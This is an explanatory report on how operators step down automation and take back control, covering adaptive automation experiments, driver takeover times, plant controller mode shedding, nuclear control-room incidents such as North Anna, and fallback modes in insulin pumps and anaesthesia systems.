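*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) tested whether shorter periods of automation harm performance. Twenty-four non-pilots did three tasks by hand for 10 minutes, had one of them automated for 10 minutes, and then took it back. They repeated this four times. They performed no worse after taking the task back than before they gave it up. While one task was automated, they did better at the other two, but this benefit faded with practice.

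The participants also had to report small irregularities in the automated task. They noticed about half of them in tracking, 40% in the engine task and 25% in fuel management. Fuel management required following the most history, because the right setting for a pump depended on the tank levels and on what the other pumps were doing. If the same is true in a cockpit, operators first lose track of the processes that take them longest to understand again.

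Much shorter cycles may cause trouble, but the evidence is mixed. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, tested six qualified pilots on a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks. Yet the pilots tracked more accurately with 15-second cycles than with 60-second ones. Cycle length made no difference to tracking in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control. The conclusion rests on how the pilots seemed to trade one task against another, which is hard to establish with six people.

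In a preliminary analysis that Morrison also published, people who could automate a tracking task for two minutes at a time performed worse the more often the task switched between manual and automated control. People who are struggling may switch more often, so the switching may not have caused the worse performance.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during the task. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved safety-related measures, such as situational awareness and responses to failures, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect is modest, and its confidence interval (0.05 to 0.55) almost reaches zero. The results were weakest when a drop in the operator's performance triggered the change. None of the studies measured whether people kept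 their manual skills in the long term.

In many of these systems the machine controls the switching, whereas in a step-down the operator does. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested how making that decision affects people in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Some participants pressed a button whenever they wanted 10 seconds of automation, and each had a partner who received the same switches without choosing them. Those who chose did worse on a second task, managing resources, and rated their workload higher. In the preliminary results in Morrison, by contrast, performance suffered slightly less when people controlled the switching themselves. Neither experiment tested confused operators, who would presumably find the choice harder.

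### How quickly drivers take over

Some automated cars let the driver do something else until the car asks for help. Researchers have timed drivers' responses to these requests far more often than they have timed pilots' responses in cockpits. The times are easy to misread, because a driver can touch the wheel well before steering properly, and can steer properly before knowing what the surrounding traffic is doing.

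Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the car's request or a critical event on the road until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

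The longest time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers may have been able to act sooner. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover. Nearly all the studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, which took only about 1.1 seconds on average.

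The evidence gets thinner with each stage of the takeover:

| Stage | How researchers can recognise it | What the reviews report |
|---|---|---|
| Hands or feet on the controls | Sensors, or a press of the manual-driving button | Largely a reflex, and much the same in different situations |
| First deliberate input | The wheel turns more than 2 degrees, or the brake pedal moves more than 10% | About 2.7 seconds on average |
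| Steady control | Smooth steering, position in the lane, distance from other cars | No agreed measure; recommended margins imply several more seconds |
| Understanding the traffic | Questions, mirror checks, choice of manoeuvre | Still low in one experiment that gave drivers seven seconds |

The margins in the third row come from experiments in which researchers gave drivers different amounts of warning and recommended one of them. Liang and colleagues subtracted the drivers' takeover times from the recommended warnings, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, 6 seconds were left over, more than twice the 2.65 seconds drivers took to make their first input. The remainder ranged from about 4 to 12 seconds across experiments. It is only an indirect measure of how long drivers need to settle, since the researchers had different standards for a good takeover. But it shows that treating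 2.7 seconds as the time a person needs to recover would be misleading.

Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve with more warning up to a point and then get worse. Drivers who get a request to take over very early may think it is a false alarm.

Averages also hide the slowest people. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers, and that individual drivers could have needed much longer than the mean. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need about 8 seconds just to make a first input.

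An operator who steps down automation may well be slower than these drivers. The car usually prompts the driver to take over, so the measured times leave out most of the time needed to notice a problem. Most participants had also practised driving for years, while a pilot may rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude.

### Handing over part of a task

The experiments give little support to the expectation that stepping down in stages is easier than taking over everything at once. The driving data do not settle the question, because the 18 features that Zhang and colleagues coded for each study did not include whether the car gave up control gradually.

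*Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* describes a laboratory experiment that compared reallocating a whole task with changing only part of it. Either the participant's performance or their heart rate triggered the change. Having some reallocation reduced errors. But changing part of the task was no better than reallocating all of it when performance was the trigger, and when heart rate was the trigger, it led to more than twice as many errors as any other combination of change and trigger. This result doesn't favour the smaller change, though a heart-rate trigger is very different from a pilot's decision to select heading mode.

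Another Navy experiment in Morrison suggests why sharing a task with automation can go wrong. When the automation handled only some of the engine malfunctions, participants had to spot each one and decide whether they or the automation should respond. Their workload rose, and they had a relatively poor idea of how well the automation was doing. The Asiana captain had a similar problem with the autothrottle.

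Wickens's review gives some support to intermediate levels of automation, and these two experiments suggest reaching them by taking back one complete function at a time. A pilot who takes over the choice of heading has a clear job, but one who shares control of the speed with a machine also has to keep track of when each is in control.

### The time budget

Whether several steps are affordable depends on how soon harm could occur. For a step-down to succeed,

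N + (k × s) + R < H

where N is the time the operator takes to notice the problem, k is the number of steps, s is the time to choose, make and check each one, R is the time to rebuild awareness, and H is the time before harm, all counted from when the problem begins.

Suppose an airliner in cruise has turned towards a wrong waypoint and will enter closed airspace in 10 minutes. The crew notice after one minute. They could disconnect all the automation at once, but the pilot flying would be busy and the crew might need five minutes to work out what had happened. Or they could take back direction, height and speed in three steps by dialling in each target, and leave the autopilot to fly the aircraft. With less to do, they might find the error in three minutes.

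Now suppose an automated car will reach a stationary lorry in 10 seconds. Its driver could take over everything at once, or take back the steering, the brakes and the accelerator one after another. All the times in the table are invented:

| Process and response | Notice | Steps | Rebuild awareness | Total | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, one step | 60 s | 1 × 20 s | 300 s | 380 s | 600 s |
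| Airliner, three steps | 60 s | 3 × 20 s | 180 s | 300 s | 600 s |
| Car, one step | 1 s | 1 × 2 s | 5 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| Car, three steps | 1 s | 3 × 2 s | 4 s | 11 s | 10 s |

In the airliner, the two extra steps add 40 seconds but save 120, so going down in stages is faster overall. In the car, they add 4 seconds and save only 1, and the driver hits the lorry. Extra steps help only if the lighter workload saves more time than the steps add, which is more likely when the operator has minutes to think rather than seconds.

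The number of steps matters less if the operator is slow to notice. If the airline crew took eight minutes to notice that they were off course, they would need 12 minutes in total with three steps and more than 13 with one, both longer than the 10 minutes available. An airline could gain more from a callout that halved the time to notice than from any refinement of the steps.

The formula is stricter than it needs to be if an early step makes the process safe. Once the pilot has turned the airliner away from the closed airspace, the 10-minute limit no longer applies, and the crew can look for the wrong waypoint for as long as the new heading stays clear. Operators only have to notice the problem and take the first step within the original limit. The driver also gains time by braking. This is a good reason to choose a first step that removes the danger, even if another would tell the operator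 more about the cause.

A budget should also allow for a slow operator on a bad day. If the formula uses average times, a large share of operators will overrun the budget. Better equipment can help. In an experiment that Morrison cites, people coped better with a return to manual control when they could act directly on the objects in a display than when they worked through a more complicated interface.

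### Finding out whether awareness has returned

R is the hardest quantity in the budget to measure, because researchers have to decide when somebody understands a situation. They have three main methods for deciding this.

In the first, researchers pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. A pilot might have to give the altitude, say which mode is active and why, and predict where the aircraft will be in two minutes. These questions cover the three levels of situational awareness, and the researchers can check the answers against the simulator's records. But nobody can pause a real flight, and pilots who don't remember a number may know where to look it up. The questions can also alert people to things they had been ignoring.

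A prediction test needs no pause, so a crew can use it during a flight. The operator says what will happen next, and the crew waits to see whether it does. The test is harder to pass by reading numbers off a display. A correct prediction can still be luck, particularly if the aircraft is flying straight and will obviously continue to, so the best time for the test is before a turn, a level-off or some other change.

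The third method is to watch what people do, as the 1996 experiment did by measuring failure detection rates. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) measured whether operators noticed changes on their displays, and used the results to decide when the automation should help. Behaviour can be observed continuously, but people can perform well without being aware of their situation, as when a driver holds the lane perfectly and doesn't know that a motorcycle is alongside.

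The measures can also give different results, so measuring only performance can miss a difference in awareness. In another experiment by Bailey and colleagues, 40 students used a simulation in which either their own brain activity or somebody else's switched a task between manual and automatic. The two groups performed about equally well, but among students prone to complacency about automation, those whose own brain activity controlled the switching had better situational awareness.

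Asking operators whether they feel informed is the quickest method and the least reliable, because they can't account for what they don't know they are missing. The Asiana captain would probably have said he understood the situation until a few seconds before impact. Manual flying may make such answers even less reliable, because an aircraft that responds properly to the controls makes the pilot feel in command, regardless of why the automation went wrong. A report of confusion is much more useful because it is usually accurate.

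### Conditions for re-engagement

A crew in the middle of a flight need a simpler test than a researcher does. There are several candidates:

| Condition for switching back on | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Prevents a hasty return | The operator may have learned nothing in that time |
| The process is back within its limits | Easy to read from the instruments | The original cause may still be there |
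| The operator feels they understand | Needs no extra work | The operator may be confidently wrong |
| The operator has predicted correctly what happens next | Tests understanding against events | Success by hand says little about the automation |
| The operator has found and corrected the cause | Removes the original error | The crew may be unable to find it |

The experiments on adaptive automation mostly used the first condition. In the 1996 experiment, the automation came back on after 10 minutes, with a warning beforehand, whether or not the participant was ready. A fixed period simplifies an experiment, but it would be too long for a mistyped heading and too short for a puzzling fault. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's policy uses the second condition, and the rule that Ong and colleagues describe uses something like the third.

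No single condition is enough to justify switching the automation back on, mainly because it may still have its old settings, as Degani's cruise control did. If a crew re-engages the automation without correcting the route, they will repeat the wrong turn, this time more confident that they have dealt with it.

The crew can guard against this by testing the automation before they depend on it. With the process stable, they read the settings the automation is about to use, such as the next waypoint, and compare them with the chart or the clearance. They say what they expect the aircraft to do first. Then they re-engage one function, confirm on the display that the mode has changed, and watch until the aircraft does what they predicted. If the trouble began at a turn, flying straight for five minutes proves very little, so they should keep watching through the next turn. They should also agree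 beforehand what to do if the prediction fails, which is usually to return to the mode they have just left.

A crew that can't find the cause can leave the suspect function off and re-engage the rest, for example by finishing the flight in heading mode with the autopilot on. This adds some navigation work, but far less work than flying by hand for hours. Switching everything back on to see what happens is reasonable only if the crew has plenty of height and time and knows how to reverse it. Leaving the autopilot off for good, as two of the Man4Gen crews did, also adds to the workload.

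Attention also starts to decline again once automation is back on. In the Navy's simulations, monitoring had become poor after about 20 minutes of automation, and the benefit of a manual period wore off in much the same way. A crew that has just recovered is therefore likely to be most alert in the first few minutes after re-engaging it. If the cause of the original problem is still uncertain, the crew could plan another check, or another short period of manual control, before that alertness fades.

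Scallen and colleagues worried that an automatic system might flip control back and forth, because the effort of taking over could raise a pilot's workload past the level at which the automation switches on again. A tired crew could do the same by hand. They can avoid it by setting a higher standard for switching back on than for stepping down. One unexplained mode change is reason enough to step down, but the crew should see the automation do what they expect at least once before they hand it the next function.

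## Stepping down in process plants and nuclear control rooms

Much of the automation in chemical plants and refineries works in layers, each sending targets to the one below. An operator who switches off the top layer leaves the lower ones working, so "drop a level" has a clearer meaning there than in an airliner's cockpit, where pilots can combine automatic systems in ways that don't fit a single order from least to most automated.

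*Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes four layers of control. Sensors and valves form the bottom layer. Controllers in the second layer each hold one quantity, such as a flow or a temperature, at a target. The third layer coordinates several quantities within one processing unit, and the fourth coordinates the units to get the best result for the whole plant.

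### Four levels on a fired heater

A fired heater burns fuel gas to heat a liquid that flows through it. Suppose the liquid should leave at 500°C. A temperature controller compares the measured temperature with this target and calculates how much fuel the heater needs. It sends that figure to a flow controller, which adjusts the fuel valve until the flow matches. Engineers call this linked pair a cascade. At the highest level of automation, a plant-wide optimiser also chooses the 500°C target.

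| Level | What the operator takes on | Fault that can cause a drop to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide optimiser | Supervision only | None, as this is the top level |
| Linked loops | Choosing the temperature | The optimiser's targets stop arriving or are invalid |
| Single automatic loop | Choosing the fuel flow, and watching the temperature | The flow controller has no valid target from the temperature controller |
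| Manual | Setting the valve, and correcting it whenever the gas pressure changes | The flow measurement fails |

At each step the operator takes back one complete decision rather than sharing it with the machine. This avoids the divided control of speed that confused the Asiana captain.

Advanced control lets a plant run closer to its operating limits, which improves energy efficiency and product quality, according to Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization*. An operator who takes over near a limit has less room for error than the optimiser had, so it would make sense to move the targets away from the limits before stepping down, if there is time.

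Some operators complete the first half of the recovery procedure by turning the automation off, but never switch it back on. Skogestad (2026) warns in *PID is the future of Advanced Control* that people may turn off good control schemes because they don't understand what the schemes are doing, though he gives no figures for how often this happens.

### When the controller steps down by itself

Industrial controllers can also drop to a lower level of automation without operator action, which engineers call mode shedding. Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer*, a manual for plant control software, describes this for a controller that takes its target from an outside computer. If no new target arrives within a set time, or the target has a "bad" status, the controller changes to a mode that doesn't need the computer.

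Engineers choose in advance how far the controller drops and whether it returns by itself when the computer recovers. An automatic return saves work, but it may surprise an operator who has forgotten about the computer, as Degani's cruise control surprised him. Without an automatic return, a person has to notice that the computer is no longer in control and then decide when to re-engage it.

The controller records both the mode the user requested and the mode that is active. A difference between them is a sign that something has changed. But Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* shows that the "no return" settings change both at once. An operator who looked later would see matching modes and might assume that somebody had chosen them.

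In Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), contributing editor John Rezabek describes a refinery heater that nearly burned during a busy start-up because nobody noticed that its temperature controller had switched to manual. The controller switched when the measured temperature rose above the top of its scale, and it kept its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Rezabek does not name the refinery, and this is one engineer's account rather than an official investigation.

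The controller's rule was reasonable. If a broken sensor gives a very high reading, a controller that acts on it will cut off the fuel for no reason, which is why many plants prefer to hold the valve in place. Here, though, the heater really was too hot. Rezabek explains that some modern instruments mark any reading outside the configured range as "uncertain", even if it is accurate. By default, the controller then treats "uncertain" as bad and drops to manual. Engineers can change this with one setting, but the people who now maintain the system may not know it exists.

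A second controller could also have limited the damage. In one of Skogestad's examples, one controller aims for a process temperature of 500°C while another keeps the furnace below 700°C. The controller with the lower fuel setting determines the valve position. If the first controller were stuck in manual, the second could still reduce the fuel, provided its own sensor was working.

### Bumpless transfer

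When control switches between automatic and manual, the new mode may set the valve to a very different position from the old one. Bumpless transfer prevents this sudden jump. Switching from automatic to manual is simple, because the valve can stay where the controller left it until the operator moves it. Switching back is harder, because the controller's output depends partly on past errors it has stored.

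A common type of controller calculates its output as

u = K × e + I

where u is the valve opening, K is the gain, e is the error (the target minus the measurement) and I is a stored term. The stored term grows while the measurement is below the target and shrinks while it is above. This lets the controller remove a small error that would otherwise persist.

Suppose a controller moves the heater's fuel valve directly, with a gain of 2 percentage points of valve opening per degree. An operator has been holding the valve at 40% by hand. The temperature is 495°C and the target is 500°C, so the error is 5 degrees. The stored term is still 55, left over from before the operator took over. If the controller simply switched on, it would calculate

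u = 2 × 5 + 55 = 65

and the valve would jump from 40% to 65%. To avoid this, the controller works backwards from the current valve position and resets the stored term:

I = 40 − 2 × 5 = 30

Its first output is then 2 × 5 + 30 = 40, so the valve doesn't move at the switch. The heater is still 5 degrees too cool, so the stored term grows from 30 and the valve opens gradually.

The Endress+Hauser manual also describes an option in which the controller, while in manual mode, changes its target to match the current measurement. The error is then zero at the switch to automatic, and the stored term becomes 40. The switch is just as smooth, but the controller will now hold the heater at 495°C until somebody raises the target, so an operator who expects it to return to 500°C has misunderstood it.

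Bumpless transfer smooths the machine's output but does not improve the operator's understanding. The operator receives a valve position that suited the plant a moment ago, with no explanation of why it worked or when it will stop working. In Rezabek's refinery, the fuel gas varied from something close to natural gas to a mixture containing much more energetic fuels, so a fixed valve opening could not supply steady heat. A smooth transfer also removes a warning, since a sudden jump in the fuel flow might have made somebody look at the controller.

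### How long a plant operator needs

Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes before a shift, which is a rough guide to how long it takes to rebuild awareness of a plant. During a step-down, this could take far longer than changing modes, since control of a valve can pass to the operator almost instantly.

The comparison is inexact. An operator arriving for work knows almost nothing about the last few hours, so one who has been supervising the automation may need less time. But the arriving operator normally joins a plant that is running well and has a colleague to ask, so someone who takes over during a fault may need longer.

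The speed of the process also limits how quickly an operator can learn from it. Skogestad gives the example of a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture, with three linked controllers. Their time constants, roughly the time a controlled quantity takes to move two-thirds of the way to a new target, are 15 seconds for flow, 150 seconds for temperature and 25 minutes for composition. An operator who takes over the composition may therefore have to wait half an hour to see whether a correction worked, far longer than for the flow.

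Operators who don't wait can make matters worse. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, retells a chemical plant incident in which an overloaded computer stopped updating the control room screens. The operators kept moving valves while they waited for a response, until some were fully open or closed. This worsened the disturbance and led to an emergency shutdown.

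Bainbridge suggested that operators could "buy time" with manual responses they had practised until they were automatic. If the situation needs more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine has to do some of them. Engineers still have to understand the possible failures well enough to prepare the responses.

### Time allowances in nuclear safety

Nuclear designers put figures on the time an operator needs. Under a common design convention, the 30-minute rule, the safety analysis does not count on ("credit") any operator action during the first half hour of an accident, so automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe during that time. The rule lets operators act sooner, but it does not show that they will understand the accident after 30 minutes.

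Designers can also calculate a safety margin for a particular action by subtracting the time the crew need from the time available, much as in the time budget for a step-down.

This calculation matters when a plant's owner wants to rely on a person to do something a machine used to do. *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (Higgins and O'Hara, 2000) proposes guidance for the NRC on reviewing such changes, based on how much they affect risk. The NRC's 2025 report adds that a risk analysis that relies on operators to recover from a loss of digital controls should consider both the time available and whether the instruments still work. An operator who has enough time according to the analysis may still have no reliable readings to act on.

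### Faults that leave the crew in control

The 2025 report also analyzes one digital control system in detail. The system adjusts a valve that feeds water to a steam generator, where heat from the reactor turns water into steam. The researchers traced how each of 22 possible faults in the valve's controller would affect the controls and displays.

In five cases, automatic control failed and the operators had to take over. Otherwise, the water level could move out of range and cause the reactor to shut down. The control room displays showed evidence of all five faults, but none of the faults set off an alarm. The operators also had to know which controls to use. In two cases they could use the valve's normal controller, and in the other three they had to use a different one.

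The other 17 faults left the automatic control working but reduced what the system could do. Eight of these gave no indication. Another made the displayed water level fall to zero, although the controller did not use that reading and was still controlling the level correctly. Stepping down in this case would transfer control from a working controller to an operator who might trust the false reading and add too much water. The NRC thought a resulting shutdown was unlikely, since other instruments would show that the reading was wrong.

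This was an analysis of a design, so it doesn't show how often real crews would miss the faults. It does show that a system can need a manual takeover without clearly asking for one. US guidance, which the NRC adopted in 2020 and explains in the 2025 report, addresses this through the design of the control room:

- The displays should alert operators promptly when automation is deteriorating, with an alarm if they need to act immediately.
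- If a process drops to manual, the display should tell operators that they are now in control and direct them to the right procedure.
- Designers should mark invalid readings and give operators a way to see the individual sensors.
- Designers should analyse partial faults as well as complete failures, and provide backups where operators need them.

These design review criteria are not legally binding. They are useful for step-downs because they do not depend on operators realising that they are confused. A display that announced "manual" and showed the next action could have helped the crew at Rezabek's refinery.

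Losing automation can also change how many people a task needs. In a study described by the NRC, Roth and O'Hara watched control room crews train on a simulator with computerised emergency procedures. The computer retrieved data and kept track of the steps, so one or two people could do work that had taken three. When it failed, the crews successfully went back to paper procedures and a three-person team. But they knew the paper method well and were still new to the computer, and the failure came early in the exercise. A crew that had always used the computer might have struggled.

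O'Hara and Higgins (2020) concluded in *Adaptive Automation*, much as Johnson did, that changing the level of automation during a task generally helps operators, though research on recovery from failures is limited. They also found few guidelines for designing systems that do this, so a nuclear plant could not simply adopt an established method.

### North Anna: when the control room could not take over

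On 29 June 2007, a small electronic component failed in the protection system at North Anna Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Virginia. The failure produced a false signal for safety injection, which pumps water into the reactor's cooling system in an emergency. The NRC sent a special inspection team, and its 2025 report sets out what happened:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:52 | The false signal stops the main feedwater pumps |
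| 17:53 | Operators start both trains of safety injection by hand, as the emergency procedure requires |
| 18:00 | They try to cancel the signal, but only one train resets |
| 18:10–18:30 | A relief valve starts to open repeatedly; operators close an injection valve by hand |
| 18:51 | Technicians begin a troubleshooting procedure to help reset the second train |
| 18:54–20:58 | The crew return equipment to its normal settings from the control room |
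| 08:39 the next day | The reactor reaches cold shutdown |

The crew worked out that the original signal was false, but this did not let them stop the equipment. The faulty train kept sending its command, so they could not operate some motor-driven valves from the control room. The relief valve opened and closed about 50 times, and some 2,800 gallons of reactor coolant flowed into the basement of the containment building.

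Manual control helped because operators could go to the valves and move them directly. The control room buttons were also manual, but they depended on the same failed electronics. A step-down therefore needs a way to operate the equipment that bypasses the fault, which switching an industrial controller to "manual" may not provide.

The crew had no procedure for a safety injection signal that would not reset, and inspectors found that the crew sometimes had to rely on their own knowledge and skill. A troubleshooting sheet was also incomplete, and following it put the safety system's logic into the wrong configuration, which staff discovered during the recovery. The NRC concluded that the crew would have taken other action much sooner if they had had an indication that the logic had not reset.

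The North Anna crew already knew that the signal was false, so the event is not evidence of whether stepping down restores awareness. It does show how much work can remain after a crew has correctly diagnosed the problem.

### What plants have that cockpits lack

Many plants change slowly enough for an operator to pause and think. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable if the operator could leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what was happening. There may not be time for this when a heater is starting up, and there isn't during the fastest reactor faults. When a plant changes slowly, an operator also may not see the effects of a mistake until well after making it.

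Plants can also have protection systems that act independently of the normal controls. For example, a separate high-temperature trip can cut off a heater's fuel whether its controller is in automatic or manual, even if the operator hasn't noticed the mode change. Airliners also have some automatic protections, but these may depend on the mode the crew have selected, as Asiana Flight 214 showed. At North Anna, the protection system itself caused the trouble, so plants with independent protection still need people who can override it.

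The biggest difference from aviation is that operators can often shut a plant down, an option pilots in cruise don't have. In 2006, excessive traffic on a computer network disabled the speed controls for two large water pumps at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, so the crew shut the reactor down by hand. They did not need to understand the network fault first.

Shutdown is not always the best choice. Nasby (2011) points out that emergency stop buttons usually cause abrupt shutdowns, and that in some water systems it is better to start an auxiliary pump. Some processes may also be impossible to run by hand because of their design. A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, so it still needs cooling. The crew at North Anna took nearly 15 hours to reach cold shutdown and had to operate many valves by hand.

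## Stepping down medical devices that control treatment automatically

Some medical devices adjust a patient's treatment automatically. A sensor measures something in the body, such as blood glucose. An algorithm compares the reading with a target and calculates a dose, which a pump, ventilator or other machine delivers. The next reading reflects the body's response, which closes the loop. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers insulin pumps, anaesthesia machines, ventilators, and systems that adjust fluids or drugs to keep blood pressure steady.

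These devices are the closest thing in medicine to an autopilot, and Ong and colleagues compare the two. They write that clinicians using closed-loop anaesthesia must understand the system's operating limits and know when to override it or switch to manual if the patient's readings drift out of the expected range. Their rule for pilots uses lost understanding as the trigger, which is harder to notice than an out-of-range reading. But a reading can also stay normal because the controller is compensating for a patient who is getting worse.

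Many of these devices can also reduce their own automation. FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. As with mode shedding in a plant, the machine steps down first, and a person may have to do the rest.

### An insulin pump with three levels

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. With too little insulin, their glucose rises over several hours. With too much, it can fall until they are confused or unconscious. The MiniMed 670G insulin pump has three levels of automation:

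1. In Auto Mode, the pump adjusts the background flow of insulin to the sensor's glucose readings. The user still has to enter meals.
2. In Safe Basal, the pump delivers insulin at a constant rate, which it calculates from past deliveries. The rate does not change with the current readings.
3. In Manual Mode, the pump follows rates programmed in advance, and the user makes any adjustments.

Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, a support page from the manufacturer, lists the conditions that move the pump from Auto Mode to Safe Basal:

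| Condition | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| The pump has delivered the minimum for 2.5 hours | Enter a blood glucose reading |
| The pump has delivered the maximum for 4 hours | Enter a blood glucose reading |
| The sensor may be reading too low | Enter a blood glucose reading |
| A blood reading differs from the sensor's by 35% or more | Enter another reading, or recalibrate the sensor |
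| No sensor data for more than 5 minutes | Nothing if the signal returns; recalibrate if the calibration has expired |

If the condition persists for 90 minutes, the pump switches to Manual Mode.

The pump detects all of these conditions, so the user doesn't have to notice their own confusion. The first two are useful even if no part has failed. A controller that has been at its limit for hours is not getting the result it should, perhaps because the user is ill or the sensor is wrong. The user can respond with a fingertip blood test, which gives a reading independent of the sensor and doesn't require them to understand the algorithm. Few pilots have such a quick way to check whether their automation is working from correct information.

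The warnings are less thorough. A white outline around a symbol on the screen marks Safe Basal. Users can turn off the alert that tells them when the pump requires a blood reading. If the sensor signal disappears, Safe Basal begins after five minutes, but the "lost sensor signal" alert comes after 30.

Suppose the signal fails at 1 a.m. while the user is asleep. The pump enters Safe Basal at about 1:05 and gives the alert at 1:30. If she sleeps through it and the signal does not return, the pump switches to Manual Mode at about 2:35.

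Manual Mode may give her less protection than she expects. The pump can suspend insulin when glucose is low or about to become low, but according to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, a user who wants this feature after leaving Auto Mode has to turn it on in another menu. It would not help her until the sensor was working again, but it could help someone who had left Auto Mode for another reason. A user who assumes the feature is already on makes the same kind of mistake the Asiana captain made with the 777's low-speed protection.

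Some alarms make the pump leave Auto Mode, including those for high glucose and blocked insulin flow. Manual Mode does not fix a blockage, because the insulin still has to pass through the same pump and tubing. The user has to clear the blockage or inject insulin another way, much as the operators at North Anna had to go to the valves.

Users can also switch to manual whenever they like, but they have to go through several menus and save the change, whereas a pilot can disconnect an autopilot with one button. The extra steps help prevent accidental changes, and a delay of a few seconds matters little with insulin, which acts over hours.

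### How often users leave automatic mode

In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents using the 670G left automatic control (Auto Mode) an average of 5.1 times a week over three months. The rate fell from 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month, which was still more than one every two days.

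*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G* breaks down the reasons. The researchers had people use the pump with two forms of insulin, and recorded 1,194 exits in total:

| Reason for leaving Auto Mode | Exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose above 300 mg/dL for 1 hour, or above 250 for 3 hours | 359 | 30% |
| Too long at maximum delivery, then 90 minutes in Safe Basal | 194 | 16% |
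| Too long at minimum delivery, then 90 minutes in Safe Basal | 144 | 12% |
| The user turned Auto Mode off | 171 | 14% |
| The user suspended the pump | 9 | 1% |
| Unidentified | 317 | 27% |

Only the exits in which users turned Auto Mode off were clearly step-downs by a person, and the counts don't show why. Users may have distrusted the pump, planned to exercise or grown tired of the alerts. In another 28% of exits, the pump had reached a delivery limit and nobody resolved the problem within 90 minutes, although a single blood reading might have been enough. This is indirect evidence that people often respond slowly or not at all, but it doesn't distinguish those who missed the alert from those who were asleep or chose to ignore it.

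*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that people left automatic control less often in a trial of a later Medtronic system. They spent more than 94% of their time in closed loop and had 1.2 exits a week on average (1.6 for adolescents and 1.1 for adults). About a quarter of the exits happened overnight. Users turned the automation off 0.3 times a week, and Safe Basal timed out another 0.5 times a week because of a missing calibration or an expired sensor. These timeouts made up about 40% of all exits, so sensor upkeep caused more exits than users' decisions did.

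No participant had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) during the study phase, which suggests that most exits did little harm. But people in a trial usually get more support than other users. The difference between 1.2 and 5.1 exits a week doesn't measure the improvement in the pump, because the second group were all young and new to the system.

Some people stop going back to automatic control. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started using a hybrid closed-loop system. Among those with enough data, average time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six months. Six children gave it up within six months, and four more stopped later. A review, *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, reports that up to a third of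 users of one first-generation system had stopped using its algorithm after three to six months. Their reasons included frustration with the technology, problems with supplies and an unexpectedly high workload.

Part of that workload comes from the safeguards, since each fallback can mean another blood test or calibration. Adding triggers could catch more faults, but users might get tired of them and turn the automation off for good, losing the protection the triggers were meant to provide.

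Medtronic's newer pump, the 780G, allows much more time before switching to manual. Medtronic's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature* explains that automatic control may stop after the pump has spent four hours delivering insulin based on its history instead of sensor readings. For the sleeping user, this would move the change to manual from about 2:35 to about 5 a.m. If the signal returned at 4 a.m., the pump could probably resume automatic control without waking her. She would spend longer at a rate that doesn't respond to glucose, but the programmed rate in Manual Mode doesn't respond to it either, so a sleeping user loses little by the delay.

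The 780G also helps with re-engagement. After the pump exits automatic control, its home screen shows what is missing, such as a blood glucose reading, and automatic control resumes once the user enters it. This step confirms that the algorithm has the information it needs, but not that the user knows why automatic control stopped.

### Anaesthesia

A closed-loop anaesthesia system can adjust the flow of a drug based on the electrical activity of the patient's brain, measured by electrodes on the head. Other systems adjust the delivery of an anaesthetic gas based on its concentration in the patient's breath.

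If an electrode comes off, the system can no longer measure how deeply the patient is asleep. For such sensor failures, FDA suggests that the device could notify the user and keep delivering the drug at a predetermined rate. Like the insulin pump, such a system would have three levels: automatic adjustment, a fixed rate, and a rate the anaesthetist sets. Unlike with the pump, the person taking over is a trained specialist who is normally close by and can see the patient. The patient cannot help, whereas someone using an insulin pump may feel their glucose falling.

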